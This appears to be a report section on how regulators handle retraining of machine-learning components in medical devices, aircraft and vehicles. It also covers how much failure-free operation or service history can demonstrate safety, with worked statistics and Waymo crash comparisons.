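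Two kinds of data would help to settle the question. One is how often each device was used, because a cleared product that few hospitals bought will also have few reports. The other is an audit of randomly chosen cases with ground truth, compared with the reports from the same hospitals. If the audit found 40 serious misses and only one was in MAUDE, the reporting rate would be about 2.5%, and 10 reports nationwide would suggest about 400 serious misses. That estimate would be very rough because it rests on one match, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to more than 10,000. If the audit instead covered thousands of cases and found no more misses than the manufacturer had declared, the low number of reports would be much better evidence that the device works.

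## Does retraining a model require a new approval?

Suppose the maker of the lung-scan software learns that the software now finds 80% of tumours instead of 90%, because hospitals have bought new scanners. The obvious fix is to retrain the model on images from those scanners. The retrained product would have the same name, purpose and program code but different parameters, so the evidence gathered before approval would be about the old model. Regulatory regimes differ on whether an authority must examine the new version before anyone uses it, but in all of them the manufacturer is the first to judge whether this is required.

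### Major and minor changes to aircraft

Under Part 21, a change to an approved aircraft design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major and, with limited exceptions, needs EASA's approval. A company with an approved design organisation can classify its own changes and approve the minor ones.

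For software, engineers support the classification with a change-impact analysis. They list the requirements, code and data that the change touches, trace what depends on them, and repeat the tests for everything affected. If someone corrects a rounding error in how the runway system displays a deviation, the analysis may show that no other function uses that value, so a few tests are enough.

Under EASA's guidance on classification, the answer depends on the assurance level. Where a failure would matter, a change to level A or B code is major unless it only moves a parameter within an already verified range. At level C, a change to the code must be deep to count as major. EASA will initially accept learned components only at level C or below, so the classification could depend on whether changing parameters throughout a network counts as a deep change. It probably should, because the parameters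 determine nearly everything the network does, but a manufacturer could point out that the code itself is the same.

However the change is classified, the retrained network needs new evidence. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* describes EASA's W-shaped assurance process, which adds a branch for data preparation, training and validation to the usual sequence of design and testing. A retrained network would have to go through that branch again even if the rest of the system stayed the same.

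EASA's exclusion of learning in use is a deliberate boundary for safety-related systems, as the agency explained in Halldale.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A US medical device manufacturer generally needs a new submission if a change alters the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining the lung software to find more tumours could easily meet the second condition. But since December 2022, § 360e–4 of the U.S. Code has let manufacturers skip the submission if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that the FDA authorised along with the device. The FDA had already accepted such a plan in February 2020, when it authorised Caption Guidance, software that guides a user through taking ultrasound images of the heart.

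The statute requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't sell a weak model on the promise that retraining will improve it.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts of a plan in detail, and the current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three. Neither is binding. For the lung software, a plan might look like this:

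1. The description of modifications names one change, which is to retrain the model so that it works with two further makes of scanner. It says that engineers will release the update manually, to all hospitals at once, at most twice a year.
2. The modification protocol says how the company will collect and label new scans, how it will retrain, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will install the update and tell users.
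3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits against the risks, such as worse results on the old scanners, and explains how the tests would reveal them.

The FDA prefers a small number of specific changes that the company can verify. Suitable changes include accepting the same kind of input from a new source, such as another make of scanner, and retraining for a subgroup of the patients for whom the FDA authorised the device. The FDA does not allow changes to the intended use, and it believes most changes to the stated medical indications would be difficult to assess in advance. A company that wanted its software to read magnetic resonance images instead of X-ray scans should expect to make a new submission.

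If the new version misses its acceptance criteria, the company should record the failure and not release it. The company may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. If the company departs from the plan, its device is generally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires another submission.

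A plan can also cover models that keep learning in use. The FDA will consider updates that install automatically, updates that differ between hospitals, and even continuous adaptation, though it suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go. The statute also lets the FDA require a manufacturer to notify it when a device does not work as intended under the plan. This requirement could cover a decline in accuracy that never produces an adverse-event report.

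### Substantial modification and vehicle software

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified (Article 43(4)). Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's technical requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A company that makes such a change to someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

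The provider of the drinking-water system might retrain it for a newer type of chlorine sensor. The system's purpose stays the same, but retraining is bound to affect its accuracy, which is one of the technical requirements. If the first assessment did not mention new sensors, the provider probably has to do a new one. If the technical documentation described the retraining and the performance to expect from it, the change is exempt. Article 43(4) states this exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale, and the wording of Article 3(23) extends it to planned retraining of a frozen model.

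The exemption resembles a PCCP but receives less outside scrutiny. The FDA reviews a PCCP before authorising it. Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance, so they would also judge their own list of foreseen changes. A provider could write "periodic retraining to maintain accuracy" and claim that this covers nearly any change. The Commission's planned guidelines on substantial modification could require providers to specify the data, tests and expected performance in the list.

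UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates to vehicles. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for three years, for its software update management system. Before each update, it must assess and record whether the update affects an approved system, changes a value that the approval relied on, or adds a function that was absent at approval. If so, the manufacturer must go to the approval authority, which may extend the approval or require new tests. The regulation has no separate rule for learned components. The network that finds lane markings is part of an approved lane keeping system, so a retrained version would probably need to go to the authority.

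| Regime | What triggers a review | How retraining can avoid one |
|---|---|---|
| EU aviation (Part 21) | A major change, meaning one with an appreciable effect on airworthiness | The manufacturer's approved design organisation classifies the change as minor |
| US medical devices | A change that alters the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The change is in an authorised PCCP and the company follows the protocol |
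| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or one that alters the intended purpose | The first assessment already covers the change |
| UN vehicle rules (No. 156) | An update that affects an approved system | The retrained model is outside the approved systems |
| US vehicles | None before release | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles |

### Why retraining is rarely a small change

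Change-impact analysis works because a programmer can usually identify the parts of a program that a change does not affect. In a neural network, almost every parameter contributes to almost every output. Adding 5,000 images of hazy runways to the training data changes how the network processes images of clear ones, and nobody can work out in advance where the differences will appear. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* lists people's limited understanding of a model's behaviour among the main challenges it addresses.

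Engineers can retrain only the last few layers of the network. This limits how much the model can change, but every image still passes through the retrained layers. The FDA asks manufacturers who retrain only part of a product how they will make sure its other functions are unaffected.

Regression testing is the practical substitute for tracing. Engineers run the new version on cases that the old version has already handled and look for any that it now gets wrong. An average score cannot replace this comparison, because it can improve even when the update introduces new errors. Suppose the old runway detector makes errors on 100 of 10,000 recorded landings and the new one on 80. If 50 errors are common to both, the update has fixed 50 and introduced 30. A pilot who has learned where the old version goes wrong could meet new errors like these in places where the guidance had always been right.

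Randomly chosen regression cases can also miss a new weakness. Suppose 1% of landings take place at airports with an unusual lighting pattern, and the new version makes an error on 5% of them. A test set of 2,000 landings includes about 20 from those airports, and the detector has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. One or two errors would also be easy to overlook. A regression set is more useful if it contains extra cases from every condition in the ODD and every failure users have already reported.

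### Testing on the same data again

A test set becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose a manufacturer trains 20 candidates, each of which would find 90% of tumours in actual use, and tests them on the same 1,000 tumours. Their scores will vary by chance, and if their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 91.8% on average. The manufacturer will choose that one, although it would still find only 90% in actual use. Real candidates share many errors, which makes the overestimate smaller, but it accumulates if engineers learn from each round of results and then test the next version on the same set.

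The FDA asks manufacturers that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent overfitting to it. The safest approach is to collect new test cases for each update. Organisers of machine learning competitions have methods that limit how much entrants can learn from a shared test set, but these methods don't help to evaluate an update that adds a new kind of input, because the old records do not contain that input.

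The test set can also become outdated, which may block a useful update. Suppose it contains only scans from the older scanners. On these the original model finds 90% of tumours and the retrained one 88%, so the retrained version fails a test that allows a loss of one percentage point. On scans from the newer machines, the original finds 80% and the retrained model 89%. If 70% of current scans come from the newer machines, the rates in actual use are

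original: 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 80% = 83%,
retrained: 0.3 × 88% + 0.7 × 89% = 88.7%.

The original model's old score of 90% is no longer a fair comparison, because the patients and scanners have changed since it was measured. The remedy is to test both the original and retrained models on current scans and report the results for each kind of scanner. This requires the manufacturer to keep a working copy of the original model.

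### How ten acceptable updates can lose nine points

Regulators often accept a new product if it is not much worse than the one before it. They set a margin, say one percentage point, for the loss they will tolerate. Suppose the approved model finds 90% of tumours and the manufacturer makes ten updates, each 0.9 points worse than the last. Every update passes when the comparison is with the version it replaces:

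90.0% → 89.1% → 88.2% → … → 81.0%.

Suppose the original software scores 90% and each update scores 0.9 points lower than the version before it. If an update may score up to one point below the previous version, ten updates in a row can be approved, and the software loses 9 points. If an update may score up to one point below the original, the first passes and the second fails because it is 1.8 points below. Under this rule, no approved update can score below 89%.

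Drug researchers call this gradual loss bio-creep. It happens more slowly if the regulator requires statistical proof that the loss is within the margin, instead of just comparing two measured scores. Suppose that for 5% of tumours, one version finds the tumour and the other misses it. An update that is truly 0.9 points worse would then have to be tested on about 135,000 tumours to have an even chance of passing at the usual 5% error level. An update that is 0.5 points worse would need about 5,400, and ten updates of that size would still lose 5 points in total.

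Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several approval policies for updates to a diagnostic model. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick people the model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. The table shows the sensitivity of the model in use at the end of three simulations. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

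| Approval policy | Updates slowly get worse | Updates improve, then alternate between decline and improvement | Developer retrains on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |

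In the first simulation, each proposed update made the model 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each update looked like a fair exchange on its own, but two in a row left the model worse on both measures. When each update was compared only with the last approved version, about nine passed and the model lost 7 points.

Comparing each update with a fixed original baseline prevented that loss, but it did badly in the second simulation, where the original scored only about 70%. Once the model had improved to around 80%, an update that lowered it to 75% could still pass because it was better than the original. Comparing each update with every version approved so far also protected the improvements. The FDA's guidance comes fairly close to this by recommending tests against both the original and the last modified version,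 although a version between the two could be better than either.

The policy in the table's last row also limits how many bad updates pass by luck. If each bad update has a 5% chance of approval, a company that submits 14 of them has a better than even chance of getting at least one approved. Feng and colleagues give the policy a budget for such errors over a fixed number of recent updates. If the budget had to cover all future updates, it would eventually run out, and the policy would block even good ones.

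US law limits a related kind of creep between products. When a company compares a new device with an older one under the 510(k) procedure, the U.S. Code requires it to use the version that the FDA cleared before any changes under the PCCP. The company can use the updated version only after the FDA has cleared a later submission that includes those changes.

The approval policies work best when the data does not change over time, but drift is a main reason to retrain. Feng and colleagues also simulated a case in which the better of two versions kept changing. Under the strictest policy, average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for keeping the original. Updates that were worse on average had looked better during the test. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that the statistical guarantees hold only if the data comes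 from the same distribution throughout the period.

### Models that change without a release

Learning in use makes this harder because there may be no fixed version to test. If 300 aircraft each carried a runway detector that adapted to its own flights, the fleet would soon have 300 different detectors. A private aircraft that makes 100 landings a year would need 180 years to provide the 18,000 landings needed to detect a doubled error rate, and its detector would keep changing throughout. Results from the other 299 aircraft would be of limited help because they would come from different detectors.

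Retraining one model on the ground with recordings from every aircraft keeps most of the benefit of new data and gives everyone the same version to monitor. The fleet would respond to change more slowly, but that seems acceptable in aviation.

The case for learning in use is stronger where sites differ greatly and ground truth is available quickly. A hospital laboratory that checks every result within a day could detect a bad local update much sooner than a private pilot could. The FDA wants plans for local updates to state which site conditions would justify a change.

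### When approval takes too long

The opposite danger is that a slow approval keeps a declining model in service. Suppose 200 hospitals use the lung software, and the decline causes 50 extra missed tumours a year at each, or 10,000 in total. If preparing and reviewing a new submission takes nine months, the software misses about 7,500 extra tumours in that time.

Now suppose the company could release the update immediately, with a 5% chance that it is another 10 points worse and that nobody notices for six months. The expected number of extra misses is

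0.05 × 10,000 × 0.5 = 250.

With these invented figures, waiting leads to 30 times as many expected misses as the risk of a bad update does. Radiologists would catch most of the misses in both cases. The balance changes if the original model still works well, because waiting then only means missing an improvement. It also changes if one bad update could cause a crash before anyone had time to notice.

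The simulations of Feng and colleagues also show that caution can delay improvement. When the developer retrained on growing data, strict testing and automatic approval led to almost the same final sensitivity, but average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5% with strict testing and 92.2% with automatic approval. This gap is larger than it would be for a typical product, because the first model was trained on only 20 cases and had a lot of room to improve.

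Going back to an earlier version is a good response to a bad update but does little about drift, because the earlier version is even further out of date. For drift, a temporary restriction is often better, as it is for aircraft. For example, the manufacturer could tell hospitals to switch off the lung software for scans from the new machines while the review continues. Regulators can also speed up some reviews, for example by giving priority to an update that corrects a measured decline.

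Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic protocol approving updates in between. A PCCP could support this if the FDA set an expiry date for each plan. Aviation could use a similar arrangement without letting models learn while in service. EASA would approve the retraining procedure, the tests and the original baseline during certification. A new version that stayed within those limits could then go into service as a minor change.

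## How much trouble-free operation would show that a component is safe?

A manufacturer may want to count years of failure-free operation as evidence that a component is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on the failure rate the manufacturer claims.

Let p be the probability that the component fails in any one hour. If the hours are independent of each other, the probability of no failure in n hours is

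(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

A component with failure rate p can therefore get through n hours by luck. To keep the chance of that luck down to 5%, set e^(−pn) = 0.05, which gives

n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p.

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p per hour, a component needs about 3/p failure-free hours. The 95% means that a component with a failure rate of p or worse would fail at least once in that time in at least 95% of cases, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

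If a failure occurs, more hours of operation are needed. The probability of at most one failure in n hours is e^(−pn)(1 + pn), which falls to 5% when n is about 4.7/p. With two failures the figure is 6.3/p, and with three it is 7.75/p.

Take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, or 3 million hours in total:

| Claimed limit on failures | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet | Time if one failure occurs |
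|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | About 5 weeks | About 8 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 10 years | About 16 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 1,000 years | About 1,600 years |

A good component can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 per 100 million hours, a tenth of the limit in the middle row, the fleet still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in the ten years.

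### What the rule assumes

The rule holds only if the hours are independent, the conditions stay constant, the system does not change and somebody notices every failure.

Independence between trials is doubtful for a frozen network, because it gives the same output for the same image. A thousand landings at one airport on clear afternoons are closer to one test repeated than to a thousand separate tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses the case where an assessor doubts that successive miles driven by an automated car are independent. In its example, consecutive failures require more further testing than the same number spread out.

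Changing conditions can make a long record misleading. Suppose the fleet completes 30 million failure-free hours, 5% of them in haze. The 1.5 million hazy hours support a limit of only 1 failure in 500,000 hours, 20 times weaker than the limit for the whole record. An operator in a hazy region would need to use the weaker limit.

If the manufacturer retrains the model every year, each version flies only 3 million hours before it is replaced, enough to support a limit of one failure per million hours. Adding the hours of different versions together requires an argument that none of them was worse than the others. Unnoticed failures also weaken the claim. If crews report only half of the failures, the fleet needs 6/p hours without a report to support a limit of p failures per hour, twice as many as if every failure were reported.

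### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the airliner limit of 1 catastrophic failure in a billion hours is not excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But the fleet in the table would fly only 90 million hours in 30 years, by which time the aircraft would be due for retirement. Even with no failures, that record would support a limit of only 1 in 30 million hours.

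Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result using Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. If the observer starts with no opinion, then after t failure-free hours there is an even chance that the software will run for another t hours without failing. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours first.

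Fixing faults as they appear does not help much, because the common faults show up early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini fitted a statistical model to failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule that out except another long run without failure.

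In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 1 in a billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculate that a laboratory running 10,000 copies around the clock would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Running the tests faster than real time could make them feasible for a system that receives one input a day, but not for a digital flight control system, which processes about ten a second.

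Designers sometimes hope to avoid the problem by having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of them fail together about 3 times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli show that testing cannot establish that failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Two independent versions would then fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose the true rate is once in 10 million. A laboratory could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. In an experiment they describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Neural networks trained on the same images might well share errors too.

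According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, part 7 of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

### How many miles for a driverless car?

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published the best-known calculation for cars in 2016. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, a fleet must drive

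3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same 100 cars. Injuries are roughly 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is below the human rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone before they sell the cars.

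### Starting from a justified belief

The figure of 275 million miles leaves out any evidence about the car from before it reached the road. In practice, the developer has simulations, test results and often a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car. Bayesian inference can include this evidence, but the assessor normally has to specify a complete prior probability distribution for the failure rate. With few or no failures on record, the result depends heavily on that distribution, including any parts the assessor guessed.

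With conservative Bayesian inference, described by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, an assessor can state a single belief instead of a full prior distribution. An example is "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than the limit". Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence, so unstated assumptions cannot raise that confidence.

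For a record without failures, the least favourable distribution is simple. Call the limit p, the better rate that the engineers aimed for ε, and the assessor's confidence that they achieved it θ. The distribution puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After n failure-free miles, the confidence that the rate is below the limit is

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Setting this to 95% gives

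n = ln(19(1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε).

The table applies the formula to Kalra and Paddock's death rate, with ε a hundred times lower than p.

| Confidence before road testing that the car achieves ε | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor who is already 90% confident needs a quarter of the RAND mileage, while one who is 50% confident needs almost all of it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that the method could reduce testing to a feasible level if confidence is already relatively high.

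The 90% belief needs evidence, and Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems that passed similar checks later proved as good as their developers believed. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes in a row. Here each success would be a driverless car known to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and no such car has driven far enough for anyone to know that. Verifying the safety subsystem could also support the belief, but Zhao and colleagues accept that developers cannot yet prove that the learned parts of a car are correct.

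The assessor's prior confidence reduces the mileage needed when there are no deaths, but can increase it when one occurs. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident as before and accepts that no car can have a death rate below 1 in a million billion miles, a floor that Zhao and colleagues use as an illustration. Under the same theorem, the assessor then needs about 1.6 billion miles after a single death, compared with 435 million under the classical rule. A death would be very surprising if the car were nearly perfect, so it shifts belief towards the possibility that the car is worse than the limit.

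Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to a new software version or environment. The assessor states how the old and new failure rates are likely to be related, so part of the old operating record can count as evidence for the new version or environment.

### What 271 million miles can resolve

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the RAND distance. The company compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published figures.

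| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | About 180 | About 1,020 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | About 80 | About 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | About 3 | About 58 |

The data clearly show rates below the human ones for all three outcomes. For the rarest, three events in 271.3 million miles support an upper limit of 7.75 / 271.3, or about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human figure. That count could rise, since Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report, but many such cases would be needed to close the gap. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the injury rate was already 80% lower than the human rate at 7.1 million miles, and it is now 82% lower.

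Results for a single city or type of crash are less certain. In Atlanta, Waymo has driven only 8.6 million miles and reports no crashes with serious injury, which its website shows as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time. Nationally, Waymo has had nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against 13 expected, but these numbers are too small to show a difference.

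It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the RAND rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. *Data*, an article on the Arizona news site tucson.com, describes one death in the crash reports filed between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have one death or none over this distance about 21% of the time. Waymo says it has too few miles to report deaths separately.

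With one death, the rule requires 435 million miles. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At that pace, it could reach 435 million in about ten months if nobody else died, but reaching the 8.8 billion miles needed for a precise estimate would take more than 40 years.

If the motorcyclist's death is left out because the Waymo did not run into anyone, a fair comparison must also leave out human crashes in which the other driver was at fault, which is not easy with police data. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so its crash rate partly measures how other people drive around its cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found that in 48 of 78 crashes serious enough to cause an injury or deploy an airbag, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from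 behind.

### How Waymo chose the human benchmark

The human rates come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The benchmark varies widely by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

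Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, the US had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate has to be compared with the rate of 3.3, because a crash between a Waymo and another car adds only the Waymo to the company's total.

Police never hear about many minor crashes, whereas Waymo must report even slight contact that damages something. The company therefore raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those rates are probably too low and understate its advantage.

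The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it suits the question of whether replacing today's drivers with Waymo's cars reduces crashes. It does not show whether the cars meet the UK's standard of a careful and competent driver, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober drivers alone. Comparing Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars is easier. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, Waymo's injury claims were 92% below those of all human-driven vehicles and 90% below those of recent models.

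An outside study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic adds that the injury crash rate was 81% lower than for humans, but that the overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. Both Austin results can be right, because they cover different periods and the institute's figure includes minor crashes.

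These figures don't cover snow, which is rare in the five cities, or freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 because of problems around construction sites.

The mileage also combines every software release since the service began, which breaks the assumption that the system is unchanged. A single release that drove 50 million miles without a serious injury would support an upper limit of 0.06 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21. To show a death rate below the human rate, a single release would have to run unchanged for about 16 months at the current pace without a death. Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, using simulations, tests and a safety case rather than the crash comparison.

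## Can service experience replace evidence gathered before approval?

Aviation already lets an applicant offer past use in place of some development evidence. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* lets a company satisfy the certification rules for software by following DO-178C, an industry guideline. The previous edition, DO-178B, set 66 objectives for the most critical software. A company that cannot show it met some of them, perhaps because it first wrote the software for another industry, may instead offer product service history, which is a record of the software running continuously in a known environment with its failures logged.

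Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in *Software Service History Handbook*, which they wrote for the FAA, list six things on which acceptance depends under DO-178B:

- control over which version of the software ran where;
- effective reporting of problems;
- stable and mature software;
- past conditions that are relevant to the new use;
- the error rates actually observed;
- the effect of any modifications.

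Applicants have seldom managed to replace pre-approval evidence with service experience. Ferrell and Ferrell call this "extremely problematic" in practice and report that an industry committee could not agree on a minimum length of service for each level of criticality. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) presents a decision procedure based on the existing guidance, and most paths through it end in rejection. At that time, certification projects considered service experience only for level D hardware, not for software.

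In other industries, relying on service experience is usually called "proven in use", a term that appears in IEC 61508 and in ISO 26262, a standard for electronics in road vehicles. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) reports that these frameworks do not specify how much a past record should count after a change. In practice, assessors often reuse all of it or discard it.

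### Applying the conditions to a learned component

Suppose the runway detector has been in service for two years and 146,000 landings without an accident. The manufacturer offers this record as evidence for two new approvals, one for the same frozen model at new airports and one for a retrained model at the old airports.

| Condition | Frozen model, new airports | Retrained model, old airports |
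|---|---|---|
| Version control | Met | Met, but the landings belong to the old version |
| Problem reporting | Doubtful, because pilots correct errors without reporting them | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Stability and maturity | Met | Fails, because the new parameters have no record |
| Relevant conditions | Fails, unless the old airports included similar ones | Met, unless changed conditions were the reason for retraining |
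| Observed error rates | Known at best for the old airports | Known at best for the old version |
| Effect of modifications | Met, because nothing changed | Fails, because nobody can trace what retraining altered |

A conventional comparison of conditions could miss the failure in the second column. Mutuel and colleagues compare the old and new environments by features such as connections to other systems, operating modes, permitted input range and data rate. All of these would be unchanged at a desert airport, since the same camera sends the same range of pixel values 30 times a second, but the network may never have processed a sand-coloured runway. The manufacturer would have to collect images at the new airports and compare their distribution with that of images from the old airports.

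### The argument for replacement

Replacement is a more serious proposal for learned components than for ordinary software, because the usual evidence is weaker. Engineers can trace handwritten code back to the requirements behind it. The FAA points out that they cannot do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, accept that the safety case for a self-driving car must therefore depend on driving, simulated and real. If all the evidence consists of trials, a landing in service seems at least as good as a landing in a test set. The full argument has three premises:

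1. Operation samples the true conditions of use, whereas a test set samples the conditions its designers chose.
2. Operation includes cases that no test designer imagined.
3. Enough operation puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

The nearest thing to a worked-out version comes from Mutuel and colleagues, who propose that a minimum period of service could support each assurance level. The period is

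hours needed = component's share of the failures / permitted failure rate,

with no more than one failure in that time. If the component accounts for all the failures of the relevant kind, EASA's limits for large aeroplanes give 1,000 hours at level D, 100,000 at level C, 10 million at level B and a billion at level A.

This test is lenient, because a component that fails twice as often as the limit allows would still pass about 41% of the time. Mutuel and colleagues also assume, because they lacked statistics, that design faults cause failures as often as random faults do. They said that the method needed further research and did not present it as ready for use.

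### Objections to each premise

Service experience reflects only the conditions that early users encountered. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter safety and note that a single test car cannot cover every region where a later fleet will drive.

Some of a system's service record may still count after its operating conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer, when difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. Their assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. Under those beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 failure-free summer scenarios. A much longer winter record would add little to this credit.

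This method works because the new conditions are easier. An assessor would find it hard to defend the same belief about a detector that has flown mostly in clear weather and is moving to hazy airports.

Service experience does reveal unforeseen cases, but it puts the people on board at risk. Suppose the detector always mistakes a certain type of solar farm for a runway, and 1 landing in 100,000 passes one. A fleet making 200 landings a day would meet the problem after 500 days on average. A simulator could have revealed it without endangering anyone, but only if somebody had thought to include solar farms.

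The record may not contain the detector's error, because the pilot may correct it. Suppose the detector gives dangerous guidance on 1 landing in 1,000, and pilots fail to correct 1 in 10,000 of these errors. Over 146,000 landings there would be about 146 dangerous errors and a 98.5% chance of no accident. By the rule of three, an accident-free record of that length supports an upper limit of about 1 accident in 49,000 landings, but the limit applies to the pilot and the detector together. If an airline wanted to use the detector without a pilot watching, the relevant figure would be the detector's own error rate, 1 in 1,000.

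The third premise is mathematically sound, but the most critical functions require more hours than can practically be accumulated. The premise is weaker still if an assessor doubts that successive miles are independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, such an assessor eventually loses confidence as a failure-free record grows, probably because a very long unbroken run starts to look like one test repeated many times.

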